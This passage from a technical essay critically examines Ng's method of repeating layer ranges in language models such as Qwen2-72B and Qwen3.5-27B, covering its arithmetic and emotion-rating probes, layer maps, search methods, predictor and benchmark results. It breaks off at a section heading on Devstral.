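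Ng's emotion questions seem to come from version 2 of the benchmark. The original version had only 60 questions, while Ng's larger emotion set has 139, which would have to come from the 171 in version 2. The scoring formula is probably from version 2 too. If so, the unaltered Qwen3.5-27B's score of 0.7394 means its ratings were typically off by two to three points. According to dnhkng's code repository, the sets are "first-pass-only". In the original procedure, a model rated the emotions, criticised its ratings and then revised them. Keeping only the initial ratings saves tokens and prevents the model from using written reasoning to improve its answer.

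The benchmark has since moved away from this format. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) describes EQ-Bench 3 as a shift from testing passive understanding to testing active skill, through multi-turn role-play in settings such as relationship conflicts and workplace mediation. This is closer to what people usually mean by emotional intelligence, but the long replies would bring back the drawbacks that made Ng abandon poems. Ng's probe tests the narrower skill of reading a scene and rating someone's feelings numerically.

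### The larger sets

Sixteen questions per probe made the sweep fast, but Ng calls this number "thin" for final claims, since a lucky or unlucky draw could change the rankings. On Hacker News, dnhkng (2026) also described the probes as noisy. For the work on Qwen3.5-27B, Ng therefore built two larger sets and retested the best candidates on them.

Math120 has 60 square roots, 30 multiplications and 30 cube roots. The original 16 questions relied heavily on cube roots, so the new mix is broader, although three quarters of it is still roots. EQ140 has 139 scenes because one was lost during preparation and Ng kept the old name. The scenes cover a wider range of social situations and emotions than the original ones. On Hacker News, Ng said the larger test was about ten times the size of the small one, but it is about eight times the size, with 259 questions against 32.

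Ng compares the larger sets to a validation set that a model never saw in training. The comparison holds in that Ng picks candidates with the small sets and judges them with the larger ones, so a configuration that was only lucky on 16 questions should lose its advantage. It is weaker in that both sizes of set contain the same kinds of question, namely roots, products and emotion ratings. A configuration that had become better at writing complete numbers, or that gave more extreme ratings, would keep that advantage on the larger sets, so showing that a gain extends to other kinds of task would take other tests.

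### Adding the two scores

Ng's combined map shows the sum of the maths delta and the emotion delta. Both probes have a maximum score of 1, so the unaltered model's score on each limits how much it can gain. Qwen3.5-27B could gain at most 0.124 on maths and 0.261 on emotions, while Qwen3-4B could gain at most 0.695 and 0.251. The sum therefore favours emotion gains in the larger model and maths gains in the smaller one, so the two models' combined maps are not directly comparable.

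Percentages make the comparison harder. The 12 per cent in the title of the blogger's post comes from dividing a gain of 0.126 by 1.054, the sum of the model's two starting scores. It does not mean that the model answered 12 per cent more questions correctly.

The sum also doesn't enforce Ng's requirement that a range improve both tasks, because a large gain in arithmetic can outweigh a small loss on emotions. The repository's analysis script lists "balanced" configurations separately, which suggests that Ng was aware of the problem, but it is safest to look at the two deltas side by side.

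### How independent are the probes?

Ng calls mental arithmetic and emotion rating "maximally orthogonal", meaning that the two tasks make such different demands that a change which helps with both is likely to be structural. This is looser than the statistical sense, in which orthogonal measures are uncorrelated.

Requiring a gain on both probes is a better design than a sweep with twice as many maths questions, because it makes superficial explanations for a gain much less likely. A repeat might raise the maths score only because the model stopped leaving off final digits, which would not help it decide how annoyed Robert is. Similarly, making its emotion ratings bolder would not bring it any closer to a cube root. To raise both scores in this way, a repeat would have to produce two separate effects at once.

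The method is weaker at ruling out explanations based on features the two tasks share. Both require the model to answer only in numbers that a program can read. A model that started with a sentence or two of preamble might hit the 64-token limit before completing its four ratings. Both tasks also give most of the credit for an estimate of roughly the right size. A repeat could therefore raise both scores by making the model follow instructions more closely or settle on a more plausible number, without improving its reasoning. This is a serious alternative to Ng's explanation.

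The developer of EQ-Bench reported a correlation of 0.97 between models' scores on it and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. This suggests that EQ-Bench does not measure a separate social faculty, but the evidence is limited because the correlation compares models of very different quality, and a large, well-trained model tends to be better at everything. Similarly, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children of different ages because both increase with age, although growing taller does not teach a child words. For Ng's purpose, the relevant question is whether the two deltas move together when one changes a single model in many ways.

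The maths and emotion scores do not move together closely. In Ng's tests of single layers in Qwen3.5-27B, running layer 10 three times raised the maths score by 0.077 and the emotion score by only 0.007. Running layer 27 twice raised the emotion score by 0.013 and lowered the maths score by 0.041. In Qwen3-4B, the blogger found arithmetic gains across a wide band from the middle layers upwards, while emotion gains were concentrated around layers 7 to 16. If both probes measured only tidy formatting, their maps of score changes by layer should look much more alike. However, the smallest of these differences may be noise, and the probes' formats differ in detail, so the results do not prove that arithmetic and empathy depend on different layers.

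An altered model that produces gibberish will fail at cube roots, emotion ratings and any other task. Shared damage, shown in blue on both maps, is therefore expected whatever the layers do, and only the shared gains support Ng's interpretation.

A third probe whose answers are not numbers would help to separate the remaining explanations. In *RYS on small language models*, Broadway added a test of multi-step reasoning to maths and emotion probes in sweeps of four Qwen3 models. In the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, only one of the 63 configurations tested improved all three measures. It raised maths by 4.5 per cent and reasoning by 18 per cent, but emotion by only 0.04, which barely counts as an improvement. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the range Broadway chose, (16, 19), raised maths by 6.7 per cent and reasoning by 23.5 per cent, but lowered the emotion score by 1.17. A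 search that required gains on both of Ng's probes would have rejected that range, even though it produced the largest improvement in reasoning of the four models.

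## Reading the first maps of layer ranges

A sweep gives every range of layers two deltas, one for maths and one for emotions. Ng's maps show each delta as a coloured cell in a grid, red for a gain over the unaltered model and blue for a loss. The start of the range, *i*, runs down the side from 0 at the top, and the end, *j*, runs from left to right. Almost half of the grid is empty, because a range cannot end before it starts.

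### Finding a range on the map

The table below is a map for an invented model with five layers, with numbers in place of colours.

| Start *i* | *j* = 1 | *j* = 2 | *j* = 3 | *j* = 4 | *j* = 5 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.30 | −0.10 | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| 1 | | 0.00 | +0.05 | +0.10 | −0.20 | −0.01 |
| 2 | | | 0.00 | +0.05 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| 3 | | | | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
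| 4 | | | | | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Column average | −0.30 | −0.05 | +0.03 | +0.05 | −0.20 | |

Each cell on the diagonal from (0, 1) to (4, 5) repeats a single layer. The next diagonal up and to the right repeats two layers, the one after that repeats three, and the top right corner runs the whole model twice. The best cell here is (1, 4), which repeats layers 1, 2 and 3.

Moving right along a row adds layers to the end of the range, and moving down a column removes layers from its start. A vertical band of one colour therefore means the result depends on where the range ends and hardly at all on where it starts. The last column of the table is such a band, because every range that includes layer 4 loses 0.20.

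Ng also averages the rows and columns and draws the results as "skyline" plots. Column averages show which ends tend to help, and row averages show which starts do. But row averages can mislead, because later rows have fewer cells and the last column makes up more of their average. In the table, the row averages fall from −0.01 for a start at layer 1 to −0.20 for a start at layer 4, even though the start makes no difference to the losses in the last column. Likewise, on a real map of 80 layers, a range that starts at layer 60 or later can only end after layer 60, so late starts will look bad if late ends are bad.

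Ng compares the maps to functional MRI scans of a model thinking about maths or emotions. The comparison is loose because a functional MRI scan records activity in an intact brain, while each cell of the map records how the answers changed after Ng altered the network. Ng also compares the maps to studies of patients with brain injuries, which are a closer parallel.

### Adding the two deltas

For one layer range in Qwen3.5-27B, Ng lists a maths delta of +0.0644, an emotion delta of +0.0975 and their plain sum, +0.1619. The combined map shows sums of this kind.

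The two probes have equal weight in this sum, but they don't have equal influence on which range comes first. If one probe's deltas vary much more than the other's, that probe largely decides the ranking. In this invented example, the maths deltas vary about five times as much as the emotion deltas:

| Range | Maths delta | Emotion delta | Plain sum | Sum after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.20 | −0.02 | +0.18 | +0.59 |
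| B | +0.12 | +0.01 | +0.13 | +0.96 |
| C | +0.06 | +0.04 | +0.10 | +1.44 |
| D | −0.08 | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.37 |
| E | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.36 | −3.36 |

The plain sum ranks the five ranges in the same order as the maths deltas alone, and the top range, A, makes the model slightly worse at rating emotions. For the last column, I divided each delta by its probe's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the deltas spread, before adding them. C, which has the best emotion delta and a moderate maths gain, then comes first and A drops to third. Rescaling isn't always better, because it also magnifies the noise of a probe whose scores hardly vary.

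### Qwen2-72B

Ng describes a large red region on the maths map for Qwen2-72B, covering ranges that start almost anywhere and end before about layer 60. The exceptions are ranges made up only of the very first layers, which form a small blue triangle in the top left corner. Nearly every range that reaches into the last 20 layers falls in a blue band down the right-hand side. The skyline plots also show that where a range ends matters much more than where it starts.

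Ng considers this partial confirmation of the three-phase hypothesis. The wall on the right fits well because it covers the layers that are supposed to decode. The top of the map fits less well because the red region includes almost any starting layer, and therefore long ranges that start at the bottom of the stack. For example, the configuration (0, 50) sends the output of layer 49 back to layer 0, which should do serious damage if layer 0 specialises in reading raw input.

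The maths map also does little to narrow the choice of range. More than half of its ranges (1,830 of 3,240) end at or before layer 60.

On the emotion map, repeating any of the last ten layers has almost no effect on the score, although the same layers are in the blue wall on the maths map. This may be because a rating from 0 to 10 is much easier to write than a 28-digit number, so damage to the layers that produce the output would show up less. The rest of the map is patchy. Ng points to a region of clear improvement around (45, 55), with regions of poor performance on either side.

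The range (45, 52) had the highest sum of the two deltas, and Ng marks it with a green circle on the combined map. It is well inside the broad maths region and close to the good patch on the emotion map. Since so many ranges improved maths, the choice of this one probably depended mostly on the emotion probe. Ng describes the regions by their colour and position, not by the size of the gains, so it is hard to tell how far (45, 52) was ahead of its neighbours.

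### GLM-4.7

Ng's clearest example of a circuit with edges comes from a newer model, GLM-4.7, made by the Chinese company Z.ai. On its maths map, Ng marks a patch of strong gains away from the diagonal, so these ranges all repeat several layers. Following the row for ranges that start at layer 35 gives this sequence:

| Ranges | Layers repeated | Effect on maths |
|---|---|---|
| (35, 36) to (35, 42) | 1 to 7 | No gain, and some losses |
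| (35, 43) to (35, 46) | 8 to 11 | Solid gains |
| (35, 47) and longer | 12 or more | The gains disappear |

Layer 46 is therefore the first layer that spoils the result. Ng concludes that a different circuit begins there and that including even one of its steps disrupts the previous circuit.

On Hacker News, a commenter asked dnhkng whether seven layers might be a universal constant. The ranges that work here span eight to eleven layers, which suggests that it isn't.

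The emotion map for GLM-4.7 has no patch matching the one in the maths map. By Ng's standard of a gain on both probes, the patch is specific to maths, and Ng accepts this by calling it a "math organ". The claims about the two models therefore differ somewhat, because the chosen block is supposed to do general reasoning in Qwen2-72B but only one kind of task in GLM-4.7.

### The recipe argument

Before trying blocks, Ng tried running one layer at a time several times over, because the broad red region on the maths map suggested that almost any extra computation in the middle of the model would help. The results were almost always worse, often much worse, and the few improvements were small enough to be noise.

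Ng argues that if each middle layer made its own small improvement to the hidden state, independently of the others, running any one of them again should help at least a little. Repeating a single layer doesn't help, but repeating certain blocks does. Ng concludes that the layers in such a block must depend on one another, with each layer working on what the previous one produced.

Ng compares layers 45 to 51 of Qwen2-72B to the steps of a recipe. The first layer might break an abstract representation into parts, the second might work out how the parts are related, and so on until the last produces a finished result. Ng offers these individual steps only as guesses. In this comparison, repeating all seven layers lets the model apply the full procedure to its own result and correct what it missed the first time.

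The seam gives this argument some extra support. A single repeated layer receives its own output, which usually differs less from its normal input than the output of a layer seven places later does. If the mismatch at the seam were all that mattered, single layers should usually be the safest to repeat. But running one layer several times is not directly comparable to running a block twice, so the fairer comparison is with the cells on the diagonal, where a single layer runs twice.

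Ng also applies the idea to how altered models fail. Ng chatted with many of them while developing the method, and the good ones seemed slightly sharper and more coherent, though Ng admits this may have been imagination. Some of the bad ones stuttered or got stuck in loops, and one suddenly proposed acting like cowboys and produced pages of "hahaha". Ng suggests that a doubled "creativity" circuit had disrupted a circuit for "social appropriateness". No map supports that guess, since neither probe measures creativity or social appropriateness. The chats do show that a blue cell can stand for very different kinds of failure that the scores alone don't distinguish.

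### Reading edges as boundaries

Ng's method finds a circuit from the edges of a red patch. It moves along a row, keeping the start of the range fixed and lengthening the range one layer at a time. A gain first appears when the range contains the whole circuit, and disappears when the range extends into the next one. Doing the same along a column, with the end fixed, would locate the start of the circuit, although Ng describes only the row in the GLM-4.7 example.

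The rule leaves some uncertainty about where the circuit ends. In GLM-4.7, the shortest range that works stops after layer 42 and the longest stops after layer 45. If the circuit ends at layer 42, including layers 43 to 45 does no harm even though they lie outside it. If it ends at layer 45, the range (35, 43) produces a gain without the circuit's last three layers, which conflicts with Ng's statement that circuits "only work whole". The map fits better with a core of necessary layers followed by a few optional ones.

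If the recipe were strict and every circuit had to run in full, gains would appear only where a range both started and ended on a circuit boundary. The map would have isolated red cells, and a row could turn red again once the range included all of the next circuit. The broad maths region in Qwen2-72B looks nothing like this. Ng says the idea of circuits originally came from the patchy emotion map. Edges can also have other causes, such as a single harmful layer or a bad seam.

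### Smaller models

Before scanning Qwen2-72B, Ng tested several smaller Llama and Qwen2 models and never found one layer range that helped across tasks. Ng could improve one ability, but another got worse. Ng's explanation is that encoding, reasoning and decoding are more entangled in small models and spread across all the layers, while larger models have enough room to separate them.

This fits Ng's view of how the structure arises. Posting on Hacker News as dnhkng, Ng compared the randomly initialised layers of an untrained model to stem cells, which develop into "organs" during training. A model probably needs only one copy of the organs that translate text into thought and back, so Ng expects repeating the entire stack to be wasteful. On this view, the organs in a small model have not fully separated, so any range that repeats one of them also repeats parts of others.

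Ng suggests that this separation is incomplete below a "critical mass" of parameters, but doesn't say how large that is. This makes the explanation hard to test, because a failure in almost any model could be blamed on its size. The maps also differ between model families, and Ng expects each architecture to have its own layout. Ng next ran a full scan of Qwen3.5-27B, which has well under half as many parameters as Qwen2-72B. Ng chose it partly to find out whether the circuits would still be there in a smaller model.

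## The wider search on Qwen3.5-27B

Qwen3.5-27B came out around Chinese New Year 2026 and soon became popular with people who run models at home, which was Ng's other reason for choosing it. Ng wanted to know whether repeating layers still helped a strong recent model, which repeats were worth the extra computation, and whether combining two helpful repeats would help more than either one alone.

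Qwen's model card lists the 64 layers of Qwen3.5-27B as sixteen identical groups of four. The first three layers in each group use Gated DeltaNet, a form of attention that condenses the earlier tokens into a memory of fixed size, and the fourth uses ordinary attention. Counting from 0, the ordinary attention layers are 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 63. Only these sixteen need a KV cache that grows with the text, so repeating a DeltaNet layer takes very little extra memory.

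### The full sweep

Ng first scored all 2,080 ranges on the small probes, with 16 questions each. The gains were again in the middle of the stack. The maths map shows a broad region of improvement that drops off towards both ends, and the emotion map a narrower one with sharper edges. Two ranges stood out:

| Range | Layers repeated | Overhead | Maths delta | Emotion delta | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
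| (24, 35) | 11 | 17.2% | +0.1203 | +0.0900 | +0.2104 |
| (29, 34) | 5 | 7.8% | +0.0644 | +0.0975 | +0.1619 |

The first range has the best maths delta and the best sum, and the second, which lies inside it, has the best emotion delta. Ng calls the shorter range nearly as good overall for less than half the overhead. That description is generous, since its sum is 77 per cent of the longer range's, but the six additional layers do not improve the emotion delta.

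The unaltered model was only 0.124 short of full marks on the small maths set, and repeating (24, 35) recovers 0.1203 of that. Any further gain in the combined score on the small probes would therefore have to come almost entirely from the emotional-intelligence probe.

### Single layers

The results of the 448 single-layer repeats mostly support the recipe argument. The largest maths gain was the +0.0774 from running layer 10 three times, and the largest emotion gain was only +0.0131, from running layer 27 twice. Running a layer more times, up to eight, did not improve on either gain.

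Ng concludes that repeating single layers can help with maths but that the emotion gains are small and unstable. None of the five layers in block (29, 34) improved the emotion score by more than 0.0131 when repeated alone, but repeating all five together improved it by 0.0975. This is the best evidence from Qwen3.5-27B for a block that works only as a whole.

### Combining several blocks

Ng then looked for combinations of ranges. The 2,080 ranges form about 2.2 million pairs, including pairs that use the same range twice. Ng's search averaged 17 seconds per configuration, so testing every pair would take about 14 months.

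Ng's beam search avoided most of this work by starting from the best single ranges and extending only the best 24 candidates at each stage. It must have drawn the added blocks from a list much shorter than the full 2,080 ranges, although Ng describes trying every possible block at each stage. Extending 24 candidates by all 2,080 ranges would take 49,920 evaluations for one stage, and the whole search made 3,024.

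With this shortcut, if two blocks help only in combination, the search will probably discard each of them before it tries the pair.

The best combination with at most 20 per cent overhead repeats (28, 34) and (43, 45), eight layers in all. It gained 0.0978 on maths and 0.1232 on emotions, a total of +0.2210, which is slightly more than (24, 35) achieved with eleven layers. The best combination of any size reached +0.2397. It repeats four blocks, (9, 20), (24, 35), (39, 45) and (43, 46), which adds 31 layer passes to the original 64.

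Twenty-three more passes than the two-block combination thus added 0.0187. Ng takes this to mean that the circuits interact, with some combinations cancelling out. They may, but the ceiling on the maths probe would produce diminishing returns even if the blocks did not interact. Both combinations have a lower maths delta than (24, 35) alone, which was already within 0.004 of full marks.

The results for one block and two are also hard to compare directly. In dnhkng's public code, the sweep runs on ExLlama, a program for running quantised models, while the beam search uses separate code built on Hugging Face's software. If the original runs had the same split, a difference of 0.01 between a sweep result and a beam result means little.

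### Ranking two million candidates

Ng trained a second model, which needed much less compute, to predict the two deltas from a description of the configuration. Ng planned to rank a huge number of candidates by their predicted scores and measure only the most promising ones.

The predictor uses XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient boosting. A decision tree sorts its inputs with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether layer 60 runs more than once, and gives a number at the end of each branch. In gradient boosting, as SciML's *XGBoost Surrogate Tutorial* describes it, each new tree trains on the errors left by all the trees before it. If *F*ₜ is the prediction after *t* trees, then

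$$F_t(x) = F_{t-1}(x) + \eta\, f_t(x)$$

where the new tree *f*ₜ is fitted to the remaining error, *y* − *F*ₜ₋₁(*x*), and η is a step size that limits how much any one tree can change the result.

Here *y* is a measured delta and *x* describes the configuration. According to dnhkng's repository, *x* lists a repeat count for each layer. This encoding is compact but omits the order in which the layers run. Repeating layers 31 to 33 as a block gives the same counts as repeating each of them in place, so the predictor must score both the same.

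Ng trained the predictor on 4,411 measured configurations and tested it on another 232, a random 5 per cent of the 4,643 total. The sweep, the beam search and the single-layer repeats together come to about 5,500 configurations, so Ng must have left some out, but does not say which in the post.

The test compares two rankings of the held-out rows, one by predicted score and one by measured score, using Spearman's rank correlation. If *d* is the difference between a row's two ranks and *n* the number of rows, then without ties

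$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Ng reports 0.933 for the combined score, 0.944 for emotions and 0.788 for maths. Ng attributes the lower maths figure to noise and to a dependence on exactly where the blocks begin and end.

These correlations are high, but the test was easy. Suppose (24, 35) is held out. Its four immediate neighbours are (23, 35), (25, 35), (24, 34) and (24, 36). Because the training set contains 95 per cent of the rows, it will include all four about 81 per cent of the time. Each neighbour is almost the same model as (24, 35), so a predictor can do well by guessing that a configuration will score about as well as its neighbours. Every row also comes from the same 32 questions, so any quirk of those questions affects both the training rows and the held-out rows.

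The correlations therefore show that similar configurations get similar scores on these questions. They cannot show that a predicted gain would carry over to new questions. To test that, Ng would have had to score the held-out configurations on a fresh set. Leaving a whole region of the map out of the training data and testing on it would have shown whether the predictor had learned more than local averages.

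A ranking can also be good overall but poor at the top, where it matters. Swapping the best two of five configurations still gives a correlation of 0.9. Ng generated two million candidates, cut them to 430,464 with filters for size and plausibility, and measured the top 100. That is about one candidate in 4,300, and a test on 232 rows gives very little evidence about accuracy at that extreme.

The highest-ranked candidate Ng measured repeats three separate layers, 19, 43 and 51. It gained 0.0328 on maths and 0.0824 on emotions. These gains sum to 0.1152, a little over half the total for (24, 35), with less than 5 per cent overhead. Ng values it as an efficient arrangement that the beam search would have missed.

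All three are ordinary attention layers, if Ng's numbering follows the order in the model card. Three layers picked at random would all be of that type about once in 74 tries. Ng does not comment on this, and one example noticed after the fact is not enough to establish a rule, but scanning the two layer types separately would be an easy follow-up.

### The re-test on larger sets

Ng then took the leading configurations from each search and measured them again on Math120 and EQ140. There were 100 each from the sweep, the beam search and the predictor, and 97 single-layer repeats, which makes 397. From the new scores Ng worked out the Pareto frontier, the configurations that no other beat on both size and score. Four remained:

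| Range | Layers repeated | Overhead | Maths delta | Emotion delta | Sum | Share of best sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (33, 34) | 1 | 1.6% | +0.0179 | +0.0945 | +0.1124 | 87% |
| (31, 34) | 3 | 4.7% | +0.0207 | +0.0972 | +0.1179 | 92% |
| (30, 35) | 5 | 7.8% | +0.0279 | +0.0979 | +0.1257 | 98% |
| (26, 34) | 8 | 12.5% | +0.0279 | +0.1009 | +0.1288 | 100% |

All four are single unbroken ranges. Ng calls this the key result because none of the elaborate searches improved on the simplest kind of repeat. Ng released the four as models in sizes S, M, L and XL.

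The combinations did worse than Ng's account suggests. Ng writes that they can produce strong raw scores but need more overhead to do it. The highest-scoring configuration must be on the frontier, however large it is, and the highest score on the frontier is +0.1288, for (26, 34). So none of the 397 configurations scored above +0.1288. The four-block combination, with 31 extra passes, fell from +0.2397 on the small probes to at most +0.1288, and (24, 35) fell from +0.2104 to at most the same score.

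Most of the visible fall is in maths. The best maths gain in the table is +0.0279, less than a quarter of the +0.1203 that led the sweep. A close comparison also shows a fall, since (29, 34) gained 0.0644 on the small set while (30, 35), which shares four of its five layers, gained 0.0279 on the large one. On 120 questions, a gain of 0.0279 would result from three or four failed answers becoming correct.

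Some shrinkage is normal when one picks the best of thousands of noisy scores and measures them again. The new questions may also have contributed, because half of them are square roots and the small set relied on cube roots. Ng doesn't give the unaltered model's score on Math120. If it was already close to 1, no repeat could have raised it much.

The emotion gains hardly changed. They were +0.0900 and +0.0975 for the two leading ranges on the small set, and between +0.0945 and +0.1009 for all four ranges in the table on the large set. The emotion gain may be real and stable, or something may be wrong with the baseline score.

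### Layer 33

Repeating layer 33 alone produced 87 per cent of the best combined gain and 94 per cent of the best emotion gain. Some single-layer repeat was bound to appear on the frontier, because no configuration can be smaller, but gains this large were surprising.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a circuit works only as a whole. When announcing the method on Hacker News, dnhkng wrote that "single-layer duplication does nothing". In the second post, dnhkng revised this to say that it "almost never" helps, but duplicating a single layer then turned out to offer the best trade-off in the study.

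Ng nevertheless considers the result "exactly what the circuit hypothesis predicts". On this reading, a core unit around layers 30 to 34 performs a complete reasoning operation, and longer ranges add a little useful context from the surrounding layers. Ng jokes that calling layer 33 a block rather than a single layer makes the story nicer.

The results don't support that reading. If layers 30 to 34 form a unit whose steps depend on one another, repeating all five should help far more than repeating one. But repeating the other four along with layer 33 raised the sum only from +0.1124 to +0.1257, and the emotion gain by only 0.0034. If the circuit is instead a single layer, the recipe argument no longer applies, because it needed several steps.

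A simpler explanation is that running layer 33 twice helps, and the longer ranges do well because they include it. All four ranges on the frontier repeat layer 33, as do (24, 35), (29, 34) and the best two-block combination. The layer appears in 1,054 ranges, just over half the map, so it could account for a large part of the red region.

But Ng's single-layer sweep contradicts this. It included running layer 33 twice, and none of its 448 configurations raised the emotion score by more than 0.0131 on the small set. On the larger set, the same change to the same model raised it by 0.0945, at least seven times as much. The two sets therefore support opposite conclusions about whether the block is indivisible. On the small set, repeating layer 33 alone barely improves the emotion score and repeating the whole block improves it a lot, but on the larger set, repeating layer 33 alone produces nearly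 all of the gain.

Ng does not mention the discrepancy, and dnhkng's repository contains no explanation of it. The repository includes the questions and code but not the original runs, so nobody else can look up what layer 33 scored in each search.

The 16 scenes may happen to be ones where layer 33 makes no difference. But the gains of selected configurations usually shrink on re-testing, and this gain grew.

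Another possible explanation is that the searches measured their gains from different starting points. Ng's post gives starting scores only for the single-layer sweep. If the unaltered model scored about 0.08 too low on emotions in the other runs, perhaps because of different software or settings, every configuration's gain in those runs would be overstated by that amount. That would explain why the emotion gains on the frontier are so similar whether the model repeats one layer or eight.

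The predictor's top candidate supports the same conclusion. It repeats layers 19, 43 and 51 together, and it gained 0.0824 on the small emotion probe. In the single-layer sweep, repeating any one of these layers can have gained no more than 0.0131, so their separate gains would add up to less than 0.04. Either the three layers strongly reinforce one another or the two searches started from different scores.

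This remains a guess, and the layers may well reinforce one another. But it is easy to check, because the model and both sets of scenes are public. The check would take four evaluations, running the unaltered model and (33, 34) on each set with the same software and settings. If layer 33 gained about 0.09 on both sets, the low figure in the single-layer sweep would be wrong, and the best evidence for an indivisible block would be gone. If it gained almost nothing on either, most of the emotion gain on the frontier would be in doubt.

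## Whether the chosen ranges help on other tests and other models

Ng's larger question sets still contain only arithmetic and emotion ratings. The first test on other material came in 2024, when RYS-XLarge was evaluated on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face has since archived. Ng had used none of the six in the search. Ng had also found the range on Qwen2-72B but repeated those layers in calme-2.1, another developer's fine-tuned version, so any gain had to carry over to different weights as well as different questions.

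### Six benchmarks in 2024

The model card, *RYS XLarge*, lists improvements of up to 17.72 per cent. These are relative changes, as one can check from the scores that MaziyarPanahi, in *calme-2.1-qwen2-72b*, published for the model without the repeat and those that an automated account, leaderboard-pr-bot, in *Adding Evaluation Results*, posted for RYS-XLarge:

| Benchmark | calme-2.1 | RYS-XLarge | Change in points | Change on the model card |
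|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 81.63 | 79.96 | −1.67 | −2.05% |
| BBH (23 hard tasks in logic and language) | 57.33 | 58.77 | +1.44 | +2.51% |
| MATH Lvl 5 (competition maths) | 36.03 | 38.97 | +2.94 | +8.16% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 17.45 | 17.90 | +0.45 | +2.58% |
| MuSR (long puzzles, such as murder mysteries) | 20.15 | 23.72 | +3.57 | +17.72% |
| MMLU-PRO (ten-choice knowledge questions) | 49.05 | 49.20 | +0.15 | +0.31% |
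| Average | 43.61 | 44.75 | +1.14 | +2.61% |

The IFEval score fell with the repeat, although dnhkng wrote when announcing the method that all the leaderboard's benchmarks improved. MATH and MuSR account for nearly all of the rise in the average.

The MuSR percentage looks so large partly because of how the leaderboard calculates scores. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* explains that multiple-choice scores count only the part above chance. If *a* is the share of correct answers and *c* the share that guessing would get right, the score is

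$$s = 100 \times \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

and anything below chance scores zero. On GPQA, which has four choices, 60 per cent correct becomes 46.7 points. MuSR has three parts with two, five and three choices, which the leaderboard rescales separately and then averages. If the repeat helped equally on all three, a rise of 3.57 points means 2.3 percentage points more correct answers, or about 17 of MuSR's 756 questions. Another fine-tune of Qwen2-72B in Hugging Face's table of results answered 47.8 per cent of MuSR correctly and scored 20.87. The calme model was probably close to that, so the number of correct answers rose by about 5 per cent, not 18.

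Whether a change of this size could be luck depends on the number of questions. The standard error measures how much a result typically varies by chance. For the difference between two accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ on *n* questions each, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

A difference of less than about two standard errors is weak evidence. The formula assumes that the two runs used separate questions. Both models answered the same questions here, which usually makes the true standard error smaller, but calculating it requires knowing which answers changed. With the formula's cautious estimate, the MuSR gain is about 0.9 standard errors, and the MATH gain of 39 out of 1,324 problems is about 1.6.

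The way answers were marked also casts doubt on the MATH result. According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), the original program looked for the answer inside one fixed closing sentence and marked correct answers wrong if a model phrased the ending differently. When Hugging Face re-marked all 3,751 submitted models with a better program, the average model gained 61 problems, and Qwen models more than doubled their scores. The repeat's gain of 39 problems could therefore come from better maths or from using the expected sentence more often. The fall in IFEval is slight evidence against the second explanation, since a model that had become better at following instructions in general should have improved on that test.

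Ordinary fine-tuning changes scores on these two benchmarks just as much. The developer of calme-2.1 made a sibling model with the same process, some different settings and longer training, but no repeated layers. MaziyarPanahi, in *calme-2.2-qwen2-72b*, reports that the sibling scores 41.16 on MATH, 5.1 points above calme-2.1, and 16.52 on MuSR, 3.6 points below it.

The average score varies less between models than the scores on individual benchmarks. The two sibling models averaged 43.61 and 43.40, and the other Qwen2-72B fine-tune in the table averaged 43.77. RYS-XLarge is about one point above the best of them. Three models are a small sample, but their similar averages make a small overall gain more believable than a large gain on any one benchmark.

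### The models built on RYS-XLarge

By Ng's count in 2026, the top four models on the leaderboard all descended from RYS-XLarge. This sounds like the strongest evidence for the method, but the leaderboard is archived and takes no new entries, so newer models can't displace these four. Developers had also trained these models further. The model card for one of them, MaziyarPanahi's *calme-2.4-rys-78b*, names RYS-XLarge as the base and lists a preference dataset, which is used to train a model to favour better answers over worse ones.

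Most of the descendants' lead came from training done after the layers were repeated. One descendant, CalmeRys-78B-Orpo, averages 51.24 in Hugging Face's table. Repeating seven layers had added 1.14 points to the average, and the later training added another 6.5. The MMLU-PRO score, which repeating the layers barely changed, rose from 49.2 to 66.8.

Repeating the layers may have made the model easier to improve. The released file stores the repeated layers as separate copies, so further training can change each one independently. The descendants may therefore have used about six billion additional trainable parameters, which is a different advantage from running the same layers twice. Telling these effects apart would require giving the unrepeated calme-2.1 the same training.

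### Layer 21 of a small model

The Qwen3-4B results are a problem for Ng's view that reasoning separates from other functions only above some critical model size. In the sweep published on Austin's Nerdy Things, ranges at layers 15 to 20 improved scores on both probes, while layers 21 to 27 improved the maths score but had little effect on the emotional-intelligence score.

Repeating layer 21 alone raised the sum of the two scores from 1.054 to 1.179. Repeating layer 22 as well raised it to 1.192, and the best configuration, (14, 36), reached only 1.202 with 22 repeated layers. Since layer 21 is in the region where emotion scores hardly move, most of its gain is probably in maths. Only two of the 16 maths questions would need to go from no marks to full marks to produce a gain of about 0.125.

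The blogger also found that 14 of the 35 single-layer repeats beat the unaltered model, and took this as a sign that small models have less specialised layers. The share alone doesn't show this, because about half of the repeats, 17 or 18, would beat the unaltered model if repeating a layer only changed the scores at random. The size of the best gains might matter, and so might whether they persist on new questions, which the blogger did not test.

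The blogger contrasts this with Qwen3.5-27B, where Ng had written that single layers almost never help. But the gain from layer 33 on Ng's larger question sets makes the two models look more alike than the blogger supposed.

Other parts of the map fit the three-phase hypothesis less well than the blogger's summary suggests. The blogger describes layers 0 to 6 as an encoding wall and layers from 30 up as decoding territory, where repeats produce garbage. Repeating layer 3 did ruin the model, but repeating layer 5 gave the second-best single-layer gain, and repeating layer 2 helped a little. The top configuration, (14, 36), repeats all the supposed decoding layers. Repeating a late layer may do harm in a short range but not in a long one. If so, the map doesn't divide the layers into safe and unsafe zones.

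### Logic or answer format in Devstral

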